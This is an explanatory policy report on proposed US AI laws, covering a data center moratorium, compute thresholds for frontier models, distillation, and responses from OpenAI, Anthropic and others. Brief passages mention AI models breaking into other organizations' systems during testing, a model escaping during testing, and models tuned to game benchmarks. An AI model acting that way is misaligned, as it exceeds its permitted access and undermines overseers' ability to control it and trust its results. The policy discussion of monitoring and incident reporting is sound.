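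Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second for the arithmetic used in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported reaching roughly 40 percent of the peak when it trained its Llama 3 model on H100s. At that rate, the time needed for 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, is

10^26 ÷ (14,300 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 17.5 million seconds,

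or about 200 days. (The ten thousand chips in the earlier examples needed less than four months because each of them was assumed to sustain the full 10^15.)

The result depends heavily on how much electricity goes to cooling. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), estimates that computing equipment uses roughly half of a data center's electricity. At that ratio, each chip would need about 2.6 kilowatts, so the site could run only 7,700 chips and training would take just over a year. Newer chips would shorten the training time because they do more work per watt.

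A site at the 20-megawatt line could train a model that crosses the threshold in the other bills, but slowly. The leading companies work at a far larger scale. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). At an average of 1.2 kilowatts per household, that is 120 megawatts, six times the line. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had about 200,000 chips in 2025, and larger sites have opened since.

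### What could existing centers still do?

On the same assumptions, 200,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A single year-long training run on them would reach 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the threshold. The moratorium would allow this. It would also let a company train models on chips it now uses to answer customers' questions.

The bill would limit AI developers more as time went on. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and had planned to double that number every year. After two years it would have had two million. With only 500,000, a training run that would have taken three months takes a year. But developers also find ways to get the same result with less computing. If their methods became twice as efficient each year, after two years the run would need only a quarter of the operations and would again take three months. The company would still make progress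 through better methods, but less than if it also had more chips.

The industry expects a lot of growth, so the halt could prevent a great deal of it. An Energy Department study that Lawson and colleagues cite found that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use between 521 and 843 by 2030, about 2.7 to 4.4 times as much. The projection covers ordinary data centers as well as AI, and some researchers think such forecasts are too high.

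A fixed supply of chips would also become more valuable to whoever already owns it. Google can use its own data centers, but a startup has to rent computing power and would pay more as demand rose. University researchers who study AI safety would pay more too. The moratorium has no exemption for small developers or research, so it could strengthen the companies its sponsors most want to restrain.

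### What would end the halt?

The moratorium has no fixed end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more further laws to ensure that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release
- workers benefit from AI, including through policies that prevent it from displacing them, and AI companies share their wealth with the public
- new or upgraded AI data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
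- affected communities can approve or reject each project
- the projects receive no government subsidies and create union jobs

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The halt would therefore continue until Congress voted to end it, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause would require someone to judge whether a vague condition had been met.

Some of the conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally. No policy can ensure that AI displaces nobody, and almost any large building does some harm to the environment. The approval requirement covers "artificial intelligence products" with no compute threshold, so a law that satisfied it might have to make companies get federal approval before releasing a spelling checker.

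However, a later law could legally end the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress can't bind the next. The list is better understood as the sponsors' opening position for a negotiation.

The moratorium would give its supporters leverage in negotiating a federal AI law. Today, AI companies can keep building data centers while Congress fails to agree on safety rules. Under the moratorium, they would need a new law before they could build more, and 41 senators could block it. The obstacles to passing the bill would also make the moratorium hard to lift. It might lead to a serious federal law on AI, or it might halt construction for years over a dispute about union contracts.

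In the summer of 2026, two states ordered pauses that are much easier to end. New York stopped issuing certain environmental permits for up to one year, Lawson and colleagues report, and Texas paused projects until officials had audited the data centers waiting to connect to its grid.

### Would construction move abroad?

One objection to a moratorium is that companies would build the same data centers in other countries. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) predicts that investment would go to allies such as Canada and Australia and compares this to the loss of American factories in the 1990s.

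The bill has a clause meant to keep companies from moving their data centers abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to any country without laws comparable to those on the sponsors' list. The ban would cover equipment for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale. Hardly any country would qualify for exports at first. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't require government approval before release for most AI products. A company that couldn't finish a data center in Ohio couldn't legally ship the chips to Toronto instead.

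Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States, but the clause also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country. Export rules already apply to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the clause would probably cover Nvidia's products wherever they were made.

For an allied country that depends on American chips, the objection is mostly wrong. American companies could still rent computing power from foreign data centers that were already equipped, because the clause restricts shipping hardware, not using it. Foreign companies could install chips they had stockpiled before the law passed. Some countries might also pass laws that meet the clause's conditions. If Canada did so before Congress, American companies could ship chips there while construction at home was still frozen, because the conditions apply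 only to the foreign country's laws. The sponsors might accept that outcome, since the new data centers would operate under the rules they want.

The moratorium would stop American computing capacity from growing but do little to slow Chinese companies further, because the United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China and Chinese companies are developing their own. Daly reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. "Surrender" overstates the effect, because American companies would keep the computing power they have. But their lead would shrink, as it would under the Sanders–Casar pause.

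The export clause could help Chinese chipmakers. A Canadian or Japanese company that could no longer buy from Nvidia would have a strong reason to buy from Huawei. The current export controls on China also depend on allies such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government might be less willing to help enforce those controls if the Netherlands lost access to American chips.

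The sponsors argue that the export ban would stop a global race to build dangerous AI, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). They point out that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, have expressed support for slowing down. But the bill's findings record that both men made their support conditional on other countries doing the same. The moratorium, like the Sanders–Casar pause, has no such condition.

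### Safety, electricity and jobs

A moratorium on data center construction would address some of its sponsors' concerns better than others. On safety, they argue that AI is advancing faster than the government's ability to understand it, and that slower growth would give democracy time to catch up. The bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction and the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

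Ocasio-Cortez's office put less weight on extinction when she filed the House version. The March announcement listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. The June release replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability," but the House bill keeps the March wording.

If the safety argument is right, a limit on computing power has a practical advantage, because inspectors can find a large construction site much more easily than they can measure a model's dangerous abilities. But the halt treats all AI alike. A data center used to design cancer drugs would have to stop expanding, while a company with a dangerous model could keep selling it from existing servers. The safety case for a halt also depends on how closely computing power corresponds to danger.

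Evidence is mixed on the argument that data centers raise household electricity bills. According to News From The States, the Congressional Research Service found little evidence in May 2026 that data centers were affecting electricity rates nationwide. Its September report describes them as one of several apparent causes of recent price increases in the region that includes northern Virginia. The report also cites two studies that modeled future growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining. Researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University estimated that average generation costs could rise by 8 percent by 2030. A team led by North Carolina State University estimated that average electricity costs could rise by 6 to 29 percent, and by up to 57 percent in some regions.

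Even if the highest of these estimates is right, a halt isn't necessary, because the government can make data centers pay for any increase they cause in their neighbors' bills. A halt makes more sense as a response to pollution or water shortages in a particular town, but the town's residents could reject the project instead.

The bill might slow the spread of AI that replaces office workers, though existing centers can already run such systems. It would also put construction workers out of work immediately. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs and said that data centers supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The 4.7 million figure covers the whole industry, including existing centers that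 would stay open and sites unrelated to AI, so it isn't an estimate of how many jobs the bill would eliminate.

Public opposition to data centers is weak evidence of support for this bill. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in November 2026, Crowell & Moring reports. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) cites polls in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their own communities. But people who oppose a data center nearby may accept one in another state. These results are much more direct evidence of support for the bill's condition that communities be able to reject a project than for a national halt.

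### Bills that charge data centers without stopping them

Several other federal bills deal with electricity costs or environmental effects and would let construction continue.

| Bill | Main requirement | Likely effect on AI growth |
|---|---|---|
| GRID Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, February 2026) | Large data centers supply their own power off the grid | Could delay many projects |
| No Harm Data Centers Act (Greg Landsman, April 2026) | Data centers pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure | Small |
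| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (Warner, July 2026) | Data centers disclose emissions, energy and water use, and must meet efficiency standards to get tax benefits | Small |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (September 2026) | Large data centers pay for their electricity and grid upgrades; permits become faster | Could speed it up |

Making data centers pay for their electricity would barely slow AI, because the chips cost so much more than the power. An H100 chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts all year uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $980 at 8 cents each. If electricity prices doubled, the owner would pay another $980 a year to run a chip that might have cost $30,000.

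The GRID Act is the exception, because it would restrict where data centers get their power. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026) would apply to private data centers with a demand of 20 megawatts or more. Starting 180 days after enactment, a new center would have to get all its energy, including backup power, from off-grid sources. A center already operating could stay connected to the grid for up to ten years if it obtained a certificate each year showing that it doesn't raise other customers' rates. Its owner could qualify by paying credits that offset the increase. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

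This could work as a partial moratorium, although the bill doesn't call it one. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, which found that only a quarter of planned data center capacity was meant to use its own power plants. The owners of the rest would have to find another power source or stop. Only 2.2 percent of the private power that developers had announced was operating by mid-2026. A company with a nearly finished building might have to leave it unused while waiting for turbines.

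The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects in *The Grid Act Is the Wrong Way to Protect Consumers* (Omaar) that the bill imposes punitive charges on data centers alone and does nothing to improve how the grid handles large customers. That criticism is fair as far as electricity policy goes. A factory that uses 20 megawatts strains the grid about as much as a data center, but the GRID Act would let it stay connected.

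The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act takes nearly the opposite approach to the moratorium, requiring federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their own electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, with Hawley one of the two Republicans opposed. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who cosponsored the bill, estimates that large data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) gives the bill's cutoff as 20 megawatts, the same as in the GRID Act and the moratorium.

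In return, the bill would speed up the approval of data centers and power plants, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, objected that it would allow "a flood of natural gas for data centers". If the bill works as its supporters hope, households will pay less for the AI industry's electricity and the industry will get new data centers sooner.

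## Does a compute threshold catch the right models?

The 10^26 threshold covers the largest training runs and exempts almost every small company, but some models below it are about as capable as models above it. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the threshold. The leading companies are also using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year.

### Where the number came from

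President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, told companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This threshold was to apply until the department wrote its own definition, which it had not finished when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (S. 2938) and the FRONTIER Act repeat the order's phrase. According to Counsel Stack, California's law on frontier models does too.

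No known model had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold.

The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but neither bill keeps it. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models, so it would exclude a specialized tool for designing viruses, whatever its size. S. 2938 isn't restricted to general-purpose models, but when Epoch AI searched for biology models in mid-2025, it found none publicly disclosed above 10^25 operations, which is below the bill's threshold.

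A compute threshold spares small firms because crossing it is expensive. At a realistic speed, H100 chips need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which costs about $139 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A company can work out whether it will cross the threshold before it starts training, and very few companies have to check. Biometric Update describes the threshold in S. 2938 as deliberately set high to leave out routine commercial AI.

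### How many models are above it?

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Only two had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). The Claude estimate was speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

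The best available forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The researchers estimated each year's largest training run from trends in hardware spending, computing power per dollar and the length of training runs. They assumed that the sizes of other training runs, relative to the largest, would follow roughly the same pattern as since 2010, then counted how many models would exceed the threshold.

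The forecast total depends heavily on investment and on how many companies stay close to the leader. The conservative scenario has about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while the aggressive one has about 80 and 528. The forecast includes only notable models and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on each new or substantially modified model, so the Commerce Department could receive many more reports than there are models in the forecast.

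Outsiders can't check how well the forecast is doing, because the leading developers now publish few details about training. In a table from May 2026, Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For some earlier models, Epoch estimated the compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which use extra computing on each answer.

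Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, would count as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act. The May table puts it at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but labels the figure speculative. According to Epoch AI, that label means the figure could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, so the true number could be anywhere from 2.2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27.

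OpenAI knows how much compute it used, and an official who could demand that figure wouldn't have to estimate it. But neither bill requires a company below the threshold to report its compute. If a developer claimed to have stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, the government would have no routine way to check.

### The same ability takes less compute each year

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the amount falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take

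10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

in 2027. A company could then build a model as capable as one at the 2025 line with a ninth of the compute, and neither bill would apply to it.

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of them, including a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates and found that their error ranges run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold, and he puts an 80 percent chance on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold.

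Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year by holding the data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. The table applies these rates to a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 and assumes chips still rent for $2 an hour.

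| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed in 2027 | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10^25 | $54 million |
| Common estimate | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 10^24 | $1.4 million |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | $540,000 |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it would let a hobbyist train a model as good as those at the threshold in 2025. Models that catch up using little compute may have learned from a stronger model's answers, or their developers may have tuned them to do well on the tests. Even the more moderate rates would weaken the threshold quickly. At 1.6-fold a year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would fall to the threshold in almost three and a half years. At threefold it would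 take about 18 months, and at tenfold about eight months.

Some models trained with less compute than the 10^26-operation threshold already perform as well as models above it. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. Grok 4 scores 147. Kimi's estimated training compute is 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's. That ratio is very uncertain, and Grok 4 may be a poor comparison. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked improvements that other laboratories had made. But even if the estimate for Kimi is ten times too low, the limit of the table's stated error, its training compute would still be below 10^26 operations.

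Smaller developers may not benefit from every improvement, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations by removing them from small models. The innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training gets larger. In one comparison Ho describes, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this holds for frontier models, a company with little compute would catch up more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the legal threshold.

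### Should the line go up or down?

The leading companies are training larger models even as efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold fixed at 10^26 will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer among the best.

Whether that is a reason to raise the threshold depends on the danger. If the concern is that the newest models will have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute, so that officials can concentrate on a few of them. The threshold should fall if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because the pathogen is just as deadly when the model took little compute to train.

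The strongest argument for a high threshold is early warning. A dangerous ability will often appear first in one of the largest models, where the government can study it before cheaper models catch up. But it may not have long to do so. The best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, while the largest companies' auditors under the FRONTIER Act could go six months between reports.

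### Distillation and computing at the time of use

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which takes far less compute than training a model of similar ability from scratch. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could distill a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations using about 6 × 10^24.

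The FRONTIER Act would count compute used to modify an existing model, but it has no rule for distillation, in which a new "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model, that would add the teacher's compute to the student's. S. 2938 doesn't mention distillation. The student could therefore fall outside both bills even if it had the ability that made officials worry about the teacher. An emergency order against the teacher could also cover the student, but only once the danger was imminent.

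DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so a frontier model might lose more of its ability in distillation. A distilled model also needs a teacher model, which officials could test first. Testing the teacher helps only if officials can also act on the models distilled from it, especially those developed abroad.

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights would need about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer. If a user let it spend 10 million tokens on a difficult problem, it would need about 2 × 10^18 operations, ten thousand times as many. Neither bill counts these operations toward the threshold. S. 2938 mentions the resources used to run a model in its definition of "computing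 power", but it covers only systems "trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

Counting this computing toward the total wouldn't fix the problem. Even the 10-million-token attempt uses only a fifty-millionth of the 10^26 threshold, while a weak but popular chatbot that gave a billion short answers a day would pass it in about 500 days. A better rule would require testers to give a model as much computing as a determined attacker could afford.

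### What counts as training?

After the original training run, a developer may fine-tune the model on selected examples and then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well on practice tasks. These later stages can replace part of the original run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages and used a smaller model.

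Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The House text of the FRONTIER Act counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The Senate text of S. 2938 has no rule on later stages of training. A court would probably count them, since they change the model's weights, but the company could argue that only the original run matters.

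It's harder to decide which company to regulate when two are involved. If a startup fine-tunes an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the new version also exceeds the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The House text is less clear on whether the startup becomes a frontier developer and takes on the reporting duties. California's law more clearly covers the company that did the large training run, because it applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. Congress could copy this wording if it wants to spare the startup.

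Neither bill expressly counts the experiments that companies run before the final training run. Transformer reports that these experiments can use a lot of compute as developers search for the best methods. A company could use 10^27 operations on experiments, train the final model with 9 × 10^25, and have no obligations under either bill.

### Revenue, users or test results?

Revenue is easier to verify than compute, because companies already keep accounts and pay taxes based on them. But revenue only shows which companies can afford to comply. A dangerous model may earn nothing if its developer keeps it in-house or gives away the weights. The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and development spending only to classify companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so these tests can't extend the Act to a model below it.

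A trigger based only on development spending would be better in one respect, because it would count the experiments, but it would still miss efficient companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A spending threshold low enough to cover those two would also cover many companies that don't build frontier models.

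The number of users is a sensible trigger for rules on harms that grow with a product's popularity, such as bad medical advice, but it works badly for catastrophic risks. A single user could misuse a model that can help make a biological weapon, and a model that escapes during testing may have no users. Nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model, because people can copy it without telling the developer.

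Test results come closest to measuring how dangerous a model is. A rule based on them could cover both Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 if they had the same dangerous ability. But somebody has to decide which models to test, and testing every model would burden thousands of developers whose products are harmless. Ordinary benchmarks could serve as a cheap first screen, but developers can tune models to them, and models soon score so high that the benchmarks no longer show which ones are stronger.

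Congress could also keep the compute threshold and let officials change it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about sixteenfold over two years plus that 180-day delay. The department would have to take such advances into account, but it could only raise the threshold. S. 2938 would allow a lower threshold, but only with a new act of Congress.

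The European Union's AI Act has a more flexible rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable. A similar power to designate models would let American officials cover a distilled or unusually efficient model without lowering the threshold for everyone. Congress would need to tie that power to published criteria and let developers appeal, or officials could use it against companies they disliked.

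## How have AI companies, the White House and other groups responded?

OpenAI and Anthropic want binding federal rules for frontier AI. OpenAI supports the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. The White House prefers voluntary commitments and wants Congress to override state AI laws. Much of the industry wants this override, known as preemption, in return for accepting federal rules, but it is the main reason many other groups object.

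| Proposal | Who responded | Position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI | Supports outside audits, but not yet the whole bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Fathom | Supports the bill, but wants officials to be able to act earlier |
| Great American AI Act draft | 203 state lawmakers | Oppose its three-year freeze on state laws |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | MIRI | Strongly supports it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Support it in their own names |
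| Data center moratorium | Data Center Coalition | Warns of heavy job losses |
| Anthropic's draft | Several AI safety advocates | Say it is too weak |

### OpenAI supports audits, but not yet a bill

OpenAI has changed its message twice since Altman called for licensing in 2023. By March 2025, the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). On September 9, 2026, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) to ask Congress for mandatory national safety rules. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal and linked it to fears after the Hugging Face break-in.

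Lehane wants common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developers didn't intend. If a model broke into another organization's systems during development or testing, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing.

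Lehane argues that the rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable models, and should not become a way to restrict open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this position because most of its duties fall on companies with high revenue and spending. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is further from it because it has no revenue test and might cover startups that modify open-weight models.

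Lehane wrote that OpenAI expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and that Congress should act before it adjourns, but he named no federal bill. This commits the company to very little, since it can decide later which bills raise the bar enough.

One press account made OpenAI's request sound stricter than it was. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among the company's demands. A federal rule requiring models to pass such an evaluation before release would be close to a license. But in the statement, Lehane described the evaluation as a step OpenAI had itself introduced before making its Astra model more widely available inside the company, and did not ask Congress to require one.

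At a later roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, OpenAI's Lehane supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an independent organization judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill.

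### Why did Anthropic write its own bill?

Anthropic had opposed preemption without a federal safety law well before it circulated its draft. In May 2025 it was lobbying members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would accept federal law overriding state rules once Congress had set a national standard, CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported in June 2025.

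Anthropic restated this position in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption unless the federal law is "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", and says any preemption should be "surgical". The framework (Anthropic, 2026) says states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

The draft bill that leaked in October would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced on the blog thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said policymakers had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill. He also said Anthropic had shared the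 text with a few congressional offices for early feedback, and that it didn't include everything the company wanted in law. According to Cimino, some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or federal level. That is probably why the draft would override state rules.

Anthropic's June position allowed preemption of state laws in exchange for a strong federal law, so the draft can override some state laws without contradicting it. But the draft appears too weak to meet that condition on at least one point. The June framework mentions licensing evaluators as a federal function. The draft has no licenses or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

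Hashim also reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The June framework said that federal law should not displace state law outside a few specified functions, and that any ambiguity should be resolved in the states' favor. Cimino acknowledged that the draft needed to match the framework more closely. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption language to make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

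Cimino said the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. This matters for whether the government could repeat its June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic intends those powers to remain available, the bill needs an explicit exception to its ban on other agencies halting models.

### Is the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for proposing a bill when other frontier labs had not. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a weaker emergency power to stop a model. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his assessment at length.

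Bullock also found improvements in the draft. Auditors would work with a developer continuously and have better access to information, though he thinks the access provision might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Hashim adds that the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

There is a legitimate reason to limit both of the powers Bullock mentions. He points out that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them more easily than anything else in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this after the June shutdown. This worry explains the judge's role in the draft well, but it is a weaker explanation for letting evaluators certify themselves, because Congress could write basic standards for evaluators into the statute without giving the president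 any new power. Bullock expects that without such standards, auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects most to the instructions for the court. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the instructions don't include the harm of leaving the model available, an omission that one added sentence would fix. If a suspension would cost $2 billion and the model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss from the disaster would be $10 billion, five times the cost of the suspension. A sensible judge would probably weigh both figures anyway, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the statute covers only the cost of the suspension.

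Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues that if Congress displaces many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time. This may be the most important objection to the draft. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. If the draft became law and its requirements proved inadequate, states could not strengthen them in the areas it covers, so Congress would have to pass another law.

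Cimino said Anthropic was still considering stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators and ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. Within days of the leak, the company promised to revise the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI

It is unclear where the other large companies stand on the individual bills. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent policy statements by Google, Meta and Microsoft with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and described them as a variety of proposals "without clear rules". Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord, which suggests that its voluntary steps might later become law. A company could accept that suggestion and still oppose every bill now before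 Congress.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, is among the technology leaders whose calls for more government oversight put them at odds with Trump. Yet on April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. The two positions are compatible, because the Colorado law mainly addressed AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, whereas Musk's best-known worry is catastrophic risk. The lawsuit is good evidence that xAI opposes at least one state AI law, but little evidence of its position on the FRONTIER Act.

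### Why the industry wants preemption

A company that operates nationwide may have to follow a different AI law in every state. If Congress adds federal rules without overriding state laws, the company must follow both. Under ceiling preemption, it follows the federal rules instead of state laws on the same subjects. Ceiling preemption also blocks future state laws on those subjects, which may matter more to the company than relief from existing ones.

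Three state laws on frontier models are most directly at stake. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes their main requirements:

| State law | What it requires | What the July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably displace |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk; developers report incidents; whistleblowers get protection | The plans and incident reports, but not the whistleblower protection |
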